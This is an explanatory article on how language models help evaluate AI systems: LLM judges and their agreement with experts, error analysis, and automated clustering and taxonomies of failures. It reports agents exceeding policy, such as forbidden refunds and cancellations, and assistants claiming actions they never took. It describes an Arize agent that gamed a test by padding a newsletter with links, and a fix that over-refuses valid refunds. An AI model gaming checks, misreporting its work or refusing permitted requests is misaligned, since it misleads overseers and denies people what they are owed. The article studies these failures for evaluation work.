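# Language models as tools for finding AI failures, writing tests and suggesting prompt fixes

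## How AI systems are tested, and where language models can help

Evaluating an AI system means giving it an input and applying a rule to decide whether the result is acceptable. Many AI products are now built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond in ordinary language. Their answers vary from run to run and can go wrong in ways nobody anticipated, so developers learn little from a pass rate about what to fix. To find that out, people have mostly had to read records of what the system did. Teams increasingly use other language models to help with this work by sorting failures into types, writing new tests that target weak spots, and suggesting changes to the system's instructions.

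### One assistant, from log to repair

Suppose an online shoe shop runs an assistant that answers customers in a chat window. A language model writes the replies. The shop's engineers have given the model a prompt, tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and code to connect the parts. The prompt contains standing instructions, including the returns policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. Engineers call the combination of prompt, tools and code a scaffold, and a model that acts through a scaffold an agent.

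A trace is the full record of one run of an AI system: its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. In one trace, a customer asks for a refund on boots that arrived 45 days ago. The assistant looks up the order, apologises and issues the refund, and the customer thanks it. This is a failure case, meaning a single run that breaks the rules, but the tone of the conversation doesn't show it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the boots example, the outcome is a refund that the shop should not have paid.

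The shop keeps a set of test cases to catch such problems before customers do. Each case pairs an input with a way to decide whether the response is acceptable. A second language model often plays the customer. Because results vary, engineers run each case several times. Consistency matters for any system that serves the public, and an assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

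Once an engineer has noticed the boots case, the fix looks easy. The engineer adds a line to the prompt telling the assistant to check the delivery date before any refund, then reruns the whole set to see whether the boots case now passes and whether anything else has broken. The case stays in the set as a regression test, which checks that a fixed failure hasn't returned. Anthropic recommends that regression tests pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop signals a problem. The set also needs cases in which a refund is correct. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude, it found that it had to include both queries that need a search and queries that don't, because testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

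### Code, people and LLM judges

Each run has to be graded as a pass or a fail. Code can check the refunds table, or confirm that the assistant verified the customer's identity first. Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject good answers in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading code expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. Its score was 95% after a researcher at Anthropic found this and other faults and the team switched to a less restrictive scaffold. People handle varied answers better, and their verdicts are usually the standard for judging other grading methods, but human grading is slow and expensive.

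An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels another model's output. It receives the trace and some criteria, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used such judges on medical material, and describes a set-up that is also typical of other fields. Researchers write a rubric, put it into the judge's prompt (sometimes with worked examples, reference documents or several judges voting), and then compare the verdicts with those of experts. The comparison matters because judges have known biases, and may favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Shuffling the order of the answers and hiding which model wrote each one help reduce these biases.

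The obvious way to make the comparison is to count how often judge and expert give the same verdict. This misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the shop's support manager fails 20 traces out of 100, a useless judge that passes everything still agrees with the manager 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

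Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall pass and fail rates but gave verdicts without looking at the traces. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, has figures that apply directly here. Suppose the manager and a real judge each fail 20 of the 100 traces, both failing the same 10 and both passing the same 70. Observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, they would both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the traces and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

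A common rule of thumb treats kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 as good agreement and higher values as very good. Bland warns that this is only a guide, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. When failures are rare, kappa will usually be low even for careful raters, so it makes sense to report raw agreement as well.

LLM judges often do well by these measures. In the studies that Li and colleagues collected, the median raw agreement with experts was 0.83 (13 studies) and the median kappa was 0.78 (10 studies). In one study, however, agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from written skill instructions, used GPT-5.5 with detailed rubrics as its judge. The judge matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90, and two runs of the judge disagreed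 with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human.

The boots case is harder. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a close real counterpart, from a set of 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with airline and retail agents from the tau2-bench benchmark. A customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy forbids cancelling. The agent cancels it, both sides stay polite, and the judge, a small model that was given the transcript but not the policy, passes the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed on only 56.2% with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a reference. In a sample of 120 conversations, human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden database changes, and the judge had passed all 11.

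A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of them. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. A rule that used no model, and only checked whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened, caught all 11 and failed 2 of the 55. This rule requires someone to record beforehand which tasks call for a change. People also found it difficult to judge whether the agent had complied with the policy. Im's two annotators agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.306, even after a meeting to align their criteria.

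Model strength explains part of the gap between these results, but probably not most of it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge on tasks that included the same airline benchmark, and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. In Im's study the same model, working without the policy, passed 9 of the 11 forbidden changes. The difference is that the judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* had a list of subgoals to check for each task, whereas Im's judges had to give one verdict on a whole conversation. The comparison is loose, since the high kappas come from 73 subgoals in 20 conversations and nobody measured agreement on forbidden actions separately. Still, it suggests that a judge does much better when someone has already worked out what to look for.

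### Error analysis by hand

The purpose of error analysis is to work out what to look for. It involves reading traces, noting what went wrong, grouping the notes and counting each group. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a widely followed version in a course on AI evaluation. Its two main terms, open coding and axial coding, come from qualitative research, where "coding" means attaching labels to text (Husain and Shankar, 2025, *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*).

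The work starts with about 100 varied traces, though the number has no deep justification. Strick van Linschoten (2025) records Husain describing it as a magic number to get people started, in notes from the course titled *Error analysis to find failure modes*. A team that has no users yet can make up inputs, for example by combining types of customer with types of request.

In open coding, someone who knows the field reads each trace and writes a free note about whatever seems wrong. They start without a list of categories, because a list would steer them towards the failures the team already expected. The note usually covers only the first thing that went wrong, as later errors tend to follow from it, and it describes behaviour without guessing at causes. For the shoe shop, notes might read "refunded boots after 45 days" or "sent customer to a returns button that doesn't exist". Langfuse,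 a company that sells software for recording traces, gives real examples in *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*. They come from a chatbot that helps a parent with phone problems in the voice of their grown-up child, and some are as brief as "Too long".

Axial coding groups similar notes and gives each group a name and a definition clear enough for another person to apply. Each group is a failure mode, a pattern that recurs across many failure cases, and the full set is a failure taxonomy. Langfuse ended up with eight failure modes, including answers that were too long for a low-tech user and replies in which the bot behaved as if it really were the child.

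The reader then goes back over the traces, marks each failure mode as present or absent, and calculates how common each one is. In the phone example, impersonating the child was the most common failure, at 58%, and excessive length was at 32%. Those figures come from only 19 labelled traces, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the chatbot. The counts help a team decide where to begin and what sort of remedy to use. It might correct the prompt at once, write a code check for anything a fixed rule can detect, or build an LLM judge for failures that require judgement. Building a judge takes substantial work, as Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode the judge should catch.

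Reviewers stop reading when new traces no longer add a failure mode or change an existing one, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Langfuse's working rule is to stop when the last 20 traces have produced no new category. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and continuing as long as there is something to learn. Their method used to be wholly manual, but in the current version a person annotates the first 30 traces alone, and an AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, which the person accepts or rejects.

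### Why teams want to automate it

Strick van Linschoten says that reading a hundred short traces takes about an hour. At that rate, if the shoe shop has 5,000 conversations a day, reading each day's conversations would take 50 hours. Reading a sample takes less time but tends to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, but at the shop's volume it would affect about five customers a day.

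Failures are harder to diagnose when agents do longer tasks. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single trace in production can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. According to the paper, practitioners still diagnose failures largely by hand, reading a few traces and forming hypotheses from them, but some patterns appear only when many traces are compared. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Husain as saying that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on Husain's projects.

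### Three jobs, and how errors travel between them

A language model could take over some of this work in three ways. First, it can group failures by turning notes or raw traces into a taxonomy and labelling new traces with it. Second, it can write tests. Given a known weakness, a generator model writes new test cases for the target model, the system being tested. Anthropic's developer documentation already recommends having Claude expand a small starting set in this way. Third, it can suggest fixes. It can use the current prompt and a batch of failures to propose a revised prompt, or sometimes a change to the tools or code.

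Each job uses the output of the one before it, so mistakes carry forward. A failure that the judge passes, like the polite refund for the boots, never reaches the grouping stage. Grouping can also lose failures. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025), another set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, describes a live demonstration in which ChatGPT proposed categories for a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool". If nobody had noticed the omission, that failure would not have been counted and would probably have had no tests or fix.

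Merging distinct problems can do as much damage as missing one. When Langfuse asked a model to group its notes on the phone chatbot, the model grouped the bot's failure to disclose that it was a support agent with its playing the parent's child. The first problem needs an added instruction, and the second needs a weaker persona. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, gives the example of a "login issues" group that would combine crashes after login with slow logins. It includes checking such groupings among the tasks that people should keep.

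Suppose some of the shoe shop's notes describe refunds given after the 30-day limit, and others describe refunds sent to the wrong card. A model files them all under "refund errors". A second model, working from that name and a few examples, writes 50 test cases about late returns. A third model then proposes telling the assistant to refuse refunds whenever it is in doubt. With that change, all 50 cases pass and the score goes up. But no test in the set would show that money still goes to the wrong cards, or that some customers well within their 30 days are now refused refunds.

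*How we used evals and an AI agent* describes a project in which Arize, which sells evaluation software, had an AI agent improve a newsletter generator until it passed a set of tests. One test checked that the newsletter included all the links from its sources, but at first it wrongly counted text such as "Booking.com" as a missing link. The agent corrected the test and reached five passes out of five, but it did so by adding a block of 20 web addresses at the bottom of the newsletter, which was no use to a reader. A person found the problem by looking at the newsletter itself.

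## Grouping failures into named types

The shoe shop's "refund errors" group hid two separate problems because the model that formed it followed the subject of the notes. Anyone sorting failures can group them by topic, meaning what the customer wanted, or by mechanism, meaning how the run went wrong. The difference shows even in a small set, such as these ten notes on the shop's assistant:

| | Note | Topic | Mechanism |
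|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunded boots after 45 days without checking the delivery date | Refunds | Skipped a check |
| 2 | Sent the customer to a returns button that doesn't exist | Refunds | Made something up |
| 3 | Said a refund was on its way but never issued it | Refunds | Claimed an action it never took |
| 4 | Changed the address on a parcel without checking whether it had left | Delivery | Skipped a check |
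| 5 | Offered Saturday delivery, which the shop doesn't have | Delivery | Made something up |
| 6 | Confirmed a new address but never saved it | Delivery | Claimed an action it never took |
| 7 | Gave a student discount without checking eligibility | Discounts | Skipped a check |
| 8 | Quoted a discount code that doesn't exist | Discounts | Made something up |
| 9 | Said it had added a voucher, but the account shows none | Discounts | Claimed an action it never took |
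| 10 | Refunded trainers without checking which card had paid | Refunds | Skipped a check |

Sorting by topic gives four notes about refunds, three about delivery and three about discounts. Sorting by mechanism also gives groups of four, three and three, but with different members, because every topic contains all three mechanisms. The shop can use topic groups to see which customers the assistant serves badly. Mechanism groups are usually more useful for repairs, since one change may fix a whole group. For example, requiring the assistant to look up the relevant record before changing anything might prevent failures 1, 4, 7 and 10. A new paragraph about refunds in the prompt would have to solve three different problems, and would not fix the delivery and discount failures.

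Most software that automates sorting failures into types either turns a description of each failure into numbers and looks for clusters, or has a language model draft a list of categories and assign every failure to one of them.

### Clustering with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model trained for the purpose computes it, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list works as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so software can measure how alike two texts are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

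cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, apply this to questions with known answers. Their system, ProbeLLM, searches for questions that a target model gets wrong and converts the wrong answers into failure modes. GPT-5.2 first compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. ProbeLLM then joins this description to the question and computes an embedding of the combined text.

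The description is there because an embedding of the question alone mostly reflects its subject. In the shoe shop, notes 1, 2, 3 and 10 would land close together because all four customers were asking about refunds. Adding the error moves failures with the same mechanism closer together, but the topic still affects the grouping because the question is still part of the text. One of ProbeLLM's clusters for GPT-5.2 centres on "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", a narrow area of physics and chemistry. A developer can learn from a name like that which topic the model gets wrong, but not what kind of mistake it makes.

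To find the clusters, ProbeLLM uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. The better-known k-means algorithm needs to know the number of clusters in advance and puts every point into one of them. HDBSCAN works out the number itself and leaves isolated points unassigned. It first measures how crowded the area around each point is, using the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour, known as its core distance. It then replaces the ordinary distance d between two points with

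d′(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

This moves points in sparse areas further from all other points. As the algorithm raises a distance threshold, nearby points join into larger groups. The algorithm ignores groups below a minimum size and keeps those that persist longest as the threshold changes.

A model then names each cluster. Given only failures, it can easily describe them too broadly, so ProbeLLM also gives it successes. ProbeLLM selects a few failures from the centre of the cluster and some from the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Suppose the shop did this for note 1, and the most similar success was a conversation in which the customer said some shoes had arrived six weeks earlier and the assistant rightly refused a refund. The contrast suggests that the assistant can apply the 30-day limit when it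 has the date, but doesn't look the date up. Without the successful conversation, a model might name the group "does not know the refund policy", and a developer would add a rule that the prompt already contains.

Five annotators who were shown four failures from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. However, the odd failure could differ in subject as well as in mechanism, so the odd-one-out test is better evidence that the clusters are distinct than that they capture how the model fails.

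HDBSCAN left many failures unclustered. The "noise rate", which Huang and colleagues define in their appendix as the share of cases assigned to no cluster, ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across five target models. They treat a low rate as a sign of clean discoveries, but an unclustered case may be a real failure without close neighbours. Their annotators judged about 94% of the generated questions to have correct reference answers, so faulty questions can explain only part of the noise.

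Teams using this method also need to read the unassigned cases. Rare failures are especially likely to be among them, since a failure that has occurred only twice cannot form a cluster if the minimum size is three. The settings also affect which failures are grouped together. When Huang and colleagues varied the settings, pairs of failures that shared a cluster at least once did so in 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target model.

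### Other ways to decide what counts as similar

*FailureScope* (2026) avoids most of the dependence on wording by grouping benchmark tasks mainly by which models fail them, giving little weight to the task text. It produced 25 clusters with only 3.0% of tasks left over, and 86.7% of the clusters drew on more than one benchmark. The clusters are not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also needs results from many models on the same tasks, which are available for benchmarks but not to a business with one assistant. A person or a model still has to read the tasks in each cluster to find out what they have in common.

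K-means assigns every failure to a group, but someone has to choose the number of groups. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working together, used 16, the smallest number at which a single family of tasks, such as spatial puzzles, dominated each cluster. This rule favours grouping by topic over grouping by mechanism, since a mechanism that occurs in two families of tasks would end up in separate clusters. The study's naming prompt ruled out vague labels such as "verification", which could describe almost any coordination failure, and required labels that described observable behaviour, such as "moved_without_confirming_layout".

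*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ProbeLLM for agents, is the clearest attempt to group failures by mechanism. Huang, Ma and colleagues point out that grouping failures by the outcome of a run can be as misleading as grouping them by topic. If an agent was supposed to deliver a report and the file is missing, it may have been unable to do the calculation, stopped before saving the result, or tried to save it and failed. Each problem needs a different correction.

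ProbeAgent therefore leaves the full task text out of the embedding. It embeds a summary of the error, the suspected cause, the conditions that triggered it, the stage of the task and a possible correction. Because all these texts describe agents failing, their embeddings are already similar, so ProbeAgent subtracts the average embedding before comparing them. A language model then labels a sample of pairs as having the same mechanism or different ones. ProbeAgent uses these labels to set two similarity thresholds, accepting pairs above the higher one as the same and rejecting pairs below the lower one. For scores between the two, the language model compares the nearest pairs directly.

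Linking pairs of failures can still produce a bad group, because failure A may resemble B and B may resemble C while A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent splits a group unless its members are, on average, more similar to one another than any member is to its closest match outside the group. The group's description must then fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If it doesn't, the group stays unresolved.

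This produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of model and scaffold. In one, the agent treats a transfer to a human as the end of the task and leaves out the required closing actions. Annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones, which is good evidence that the descriptions are precise. But one description for every 2.3 failures is a lot for a developer to read, and someone may have to merge them again before deciding what to fix first.

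### Drafting the categories with a model

Pasting all the notes into one prompt and asking for groups is much simpler than clustering embeddings. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) compares the two methods. Atla makes evaluation tools and ran the test itself. It tuned both methods to produce between five and ten groups, and an LLM judge rated 87.5% of the descriptions from clustering as specific, against 54.7% of those from the single prompt. For example, the single prompt produced a group called "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand over to a support agent.

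The size of the difference is uncertain because, on a small set, the judge missed more than a quarter of the cases that human annotators had identified (a recall of 0.714). The test also measured how specific the descriptions were, not whether each group contained the right failures.

A model can also work through the notes in batches and revise its categories as it goes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline of this kind called ErrorMap, which first analyzes each failure separately. The analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, looks for each item in the wrong answer, and identifies the first major error.

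One question in the data asked what the drug Tasmar contains. The reference answer listed the active ingredient and all the inactive ones. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and then described the drug's uses and side effects. The analyst labeled this failure "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

A model builds the taxonomy from these short labels. It reads a batch of up to 500 labels, with the number of times each occurs, and drafts at most 25 categories, each with a name and a description of no more than 30 words. With each further batch, the model rates and revises its list, and it finally checks the list for overlaps. A separate prompt assigns every label to one category. The process can repeat inside each category, down to three levels. For instance, "Missing Required Element" contains "Missing Contextual Details", which contains "Background Context Omission".

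ErrorMap tries to keep topics out of its categories by prompting the model to name the skill that failed. The prompts include "Factual Error" as a better name than "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". This approach is easier to adjust than an embedding, because a team that wants topic groups can change the prompt. But it also makes the categories broad, so "Factual Error" covers mistakes about anatomy, history and law, which may need different remedies.

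### ErrorAtlas and how well it fits

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap to build a general taxonomy, ErrorAtlas. They took the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of the failures for each pair of model and dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b grouped these into 17 top-level categories. The most common were missing required elements, at 15.6% of failures, and misread specifications, at 11.5%. A fixed list like this lets people compare models over time without drafting new categories for each comparison.

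About 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH fell into categories that have little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out part of the answer. People consider these benchmarks difficult because of the reasoning they require, but if the labels are right, a model could score much higher on them without reasoning any better.

The paper reports that the 17 categories covered 95.2% of 7,049 failures. The rest were too hard to analyse or belonged to rare categories that the final list leaves out. The taxonomy apparently came from these same failures, so the figure doesn't show how well it would fit new kinds of failure. High coverage is also fairly easy to reach with broad categories such as "Logical Reasoning Error", which can include a very wide range of wrong answers.

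Accuracy was 92%, but the test was lenient. For each failure, a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, chose the better fit between the label ErrorMap had assigned and a random label from the taxonomy. For the Tasmar answer, the most plausible alternative to "Missing Required Element" is "Specification Misinterpretation", because GPT-4o may have misunderstood the question. A random label is much more likely to be something like "Unit Conversion Error", which is easy to reject.

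ErrorMap could score about 94% on this test with every label wrong. Suppose it gave every failure the second-best category, and the judge always chose the better of the two labels it saw. If the alternative were drawn evenly from the other 16 categories, it would be the best label only once in 16 times, and the judge would choose ErrorMap's label the other 15. The reported 92% therefore rules out wild mistakes, but it doesn't show that the pipeline can distinguish similar categories. ProbeAgent's annotators had a harder task, since the wrong descriptions they saw were similar to the right ones.

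ErrorMap also produced a distribution of error types similar to the one in MMLU-Pro, which classified GPT-4o's errors by hand. The two classifications could still disagree about individual errors, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Some failures have no single correct category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model stating that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome. This could be a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do, but ErrorMap has to choose one.

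### IBM's CLEAR

Teams that don't want to build a pipeline can use IBM's *CLEAR*, an open-source toolkit. An LLM judge scores each response and writes a critique. The software finds points that recur across the critiques, counts them, and displays them on a dashboard where developers can open the examples behind each one. *CLEAR* (2025) describes three ways to run it. The judge can look for problems freely, start from a user's list and add to it, or use only that list. The last option suits a team that already has a taxonomy from analyzing errors by hand.

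A later version, *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026), works on agent traces. It has the judge assess each step as well as the whole trace, and groups the critiques separately for each component of the agent. In an agent called CUGA, the planning components tended to refer to functions that didn't exist, while a component that planned code failed to account for some services returning their results over several pages. A single list for the whole agent would have made it harder to see which prompt to change. The choice of judge also affected the critiques. GPT-5 wrote longer and more specific problem descriptions than gpt-oss-120b did for the same behaviour.

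Yehudai and colleagues report strong alignment with human labels, but their results are mixed. They used 117 traces from TRAIL, a dataset with human-labelled errors, and mapped CLEAR's groups to 12 of TRAIL's categories. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are predicted. When partial matches between categories were counted, CLEAR's F1 over all labels was 0.497 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.427 with gpt-oss-120b. A rule that gave every trace the four most common categories scored 0.459.

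CLEAR did better when every category counted equally, however common it was. On that measure, GPT-5 scored 0.459, compared with 0.199 for the simple rule and 0.288 for random guesses weighted by how common each category was. So the tool picks up less common problems that the simple rule misses, but its labels for individual traces are far from reliable.

### Sorting failures one at a time

A person sorting a stack of notes would probably start a pile with the first, then decide whether each further note belongs in an existing pile. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) automate this in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*. A model first describes the most important problem in each failed answer. It then compares each description with the current list of types and either adds one to the count of an existing type or creates a new type with a name and a short definition.

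The method uses only answers that have already failed a test, because in early trials the models tended to invent problems in correct answers. It also limits each answer to one problem. When Chirkova and colleagues allowed several, GPT-4o tended to report three every time.

They evaluated both stages on 297 failures they annotated themselves. Strong models described the same problem as the annotator in about two thirds of cases (66.3% for GPT-4o). On a subset of 100 failures, two human annotators gave matching descriptions 57% of the time. A language model judged whether descriptions matched, and it sometimes rejected two wordings of the same problem, but by this measure the models agreed with a person about as often as people agreed with each other.

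Agreement on the groups was much lower. Chirkova and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which works on pairs of failures and corrects for chance in much the same way as Cohen's kappa:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, and E is the number expected by chance, given the group sizes. M is the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together. The ten shoe-shop notes make 45 pairs. Sorting by topic and sorting by mechanism each put 12 pairs together, so M is 12 and E is 12 × 12 / 45 = 3.2. Only notes 1 and 10 are together in both groupings, so S is 1. Identical groupings would have an ARI of 1, but the ARI here is (1 − 3.2) / (12 − 3.2) = −0.25, which is slightly worse than chance.

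On the real failures, GPT-4o's one-at-a-time grouping had an average ARI of 0.14 with the human annotators. The same method reached 0.73 on synthetic data, where GPT-4o had reworded a fixed set of problems many times. It can evidently recognise the same problem in different words, but it doesn't reproduce a particular person's decision about which problems belong together. In a pizza-ordering task, for example, the annotator kept wrong toppings and wrong variables apart, while the model merged them as "Entity Mislabeling". The score of 0.14 also includes errors from the first stage, because the model was grouping its own descriptions, about a third of which didn't match the annotator's.

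This affects the counts that teams use to set priorities. In a task of rewriting toxic sentences politely, GPT-4o's report identified the types of failure fairly well but counted them poorly. Both GPT-4o and the annotator listed sentences that remained toxic as the most common problem, but GPT-4o counted 12 of these and the annotator 7. GPT-4o also counted 2 refusals, while the annotator counted 6.

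Putting all the descriptions into one prompt worked about as well on the real data, with an ARI of 0.15 for GPT-4o, but those sets had at most 38 failures each. On synthetic data, GPT-4o's score with a single prompt fell from 1 for 100 descriptions to 0.05 for 1,000, while the score for the one-at-a-time method fell much less. This supports Atla's view that a single prompt doesn't scale.

Clustering embeddings did worst, which seems to contradict Atla's result. HDBSCAN's ARI was 0.01 on the real data and k-means scored 0.05. This is probably partly because Chirkova and colleagues used embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and because a few dozen failures give a density-based method little data. The two tests also measured different things, as Atla looked at how specific the descriptions were and Chirkova and colleagues looked at which failures were grouped together. For a small set,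 the evidence favours using a prompt. For many thousands of failures, clustering takes much less computation than asking a model about each one, but there is little evidence that it forms the right groups.

Sorting failures one at a time lets a team add new ones after it has built its taxonomy, but types created early can influence all later sorting. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) reduces this problem by prompting the model to state the most likely mechanism before looking for a matching group, and by letting it rename a group whose name or description would mislead later sorting. With embeddings, software can place a new failure in the nearest existing cluster, but new types appear only when it clusters everything again. After reclustering, Atla matches the old and new clusters by how many failures they share, so a team can follow a failure mode from one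 month to the next.

Rough groups can still lead to useful repairs. Chirkova and colleagues built simple systems for three tasks and revised each one twice using reports from GPT-4.1. On a task about understanding dates, the score rose from 4% to 62%. Part of that gain came from getting the system to answer in a format the grading code accepted, since the largest group in the first report contained 29 correct answers that the code had rejected because of their format. Chirkova and colleagues recommend looking at a few examples of each failure type before acting on its name.

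## Whether automated failure labels measure anything stable

People use "failure mode" to mean several different things. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four, which the boots refund illustrates. The refund is an event, one thing that went wrong in one trace. "Skipped a check" is a category that someone chose to group the refund with other events. A hidden pattern in the assistant's behavior may underlie the category, such as applying the 30-day limit only when the customer mentions a date. The fourth meaning is the repair, such as code that blocks refunds until the assistant has looked up the delivery date.

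The number of categories in a failure taxonomy, such as ErrorAtlas's 17, depends on how finely a team divides failures. Arbuzov and colleagues treat categories as a noisy stand-in for hidden patterns because nobody can observe those patterns directly, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how noisy the categories are. Repairs also don't match categories one to one. Giving a model a Python interpreter can reduce errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates, which a taxonomy might list as five categories.

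Suppose the shoe shop's dashboard shows that skipped checks fell from 40% of failures to 25%. The assistant may have improved, or the model labeling the failures may have applied that label differently. To rule out the second explanation, the shop needs to know whether the labels would be the same with another prompt, another model or a human labeler.

### When a failure fits two categories

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure a single failure mode, Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school-level maths problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records, 1,546 of them failures. Claude Sonnet 5 read each answer alongside the question and the correct result, and quoted any evidence of Collapse,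 Reasoning Drift (the early steps are right, but a later error spreads through the rest) or broken formatting. A fourth category covered everything else. On a first reading, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

But the inspector looked for each type separately, so one failure could have evidence for several. To give each failure one label, a classifier checked for the types in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. In 50.1% of failures there was evidence for more than one type, nearly always Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this overlap likely, since a model that notices a clause and later drops it will often have taken correct early steps before making an error that spreads.

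With this much overlap, the order of the tests largely determines the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 failures fit only category A, 10 fit only B, and 50 fit both. If the classifier tests for A first, A gets 90% of the failures and B gets 10%. If it tests for B first, B gets 60% and A 40%, so the most common category changes even though the failures and the evidence are the same.

Beesetty tried all six possible orders of the tests on the real data. Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Collapse was the most common category in three orders, and Drift was in the other three. Swapping only the Collapse and Drift tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures were 50.0% Collapse with one order and 77.4% Drift with the other.

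Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because the overlap varied from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b. Sonnet 5 was also the only model whose most common category stayed the same after the swap. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have judged them differently from the other models' failures because it was inspecting its own answers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

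The share of failures with any evidence of Collapse doesn't depend on the tie-breaking order. It ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. Pipelines that ask a language model to pick a single category, as ErrorMap does, also have to break ties, but the language model does this internally, so there is no explicit order to swap.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

The order-free figure is useful only if the inspector labels Collapse correctly. Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages judge 179 of the answers. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also judged whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Their agreement with the inspector on that question was barely above chance (kappa 0.093).

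The inspector and the native speaker both found Collapse in 38 of these answers, and neither found it in 34. The inspector alone found it in 56, and the native speaker alone in 14. They agreed 50.7% of the time, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

This result could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, the model isn't good enough, or its instructions were at fault. To find out, a second native speaker of each language labelled the same 142 answers without seeing the first set of labels. On the 121 answers where both speakers gave a definite verdict, their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither set had a kappa above 0.094 with the inspector's labels. So people could apply the category fairly consistently.

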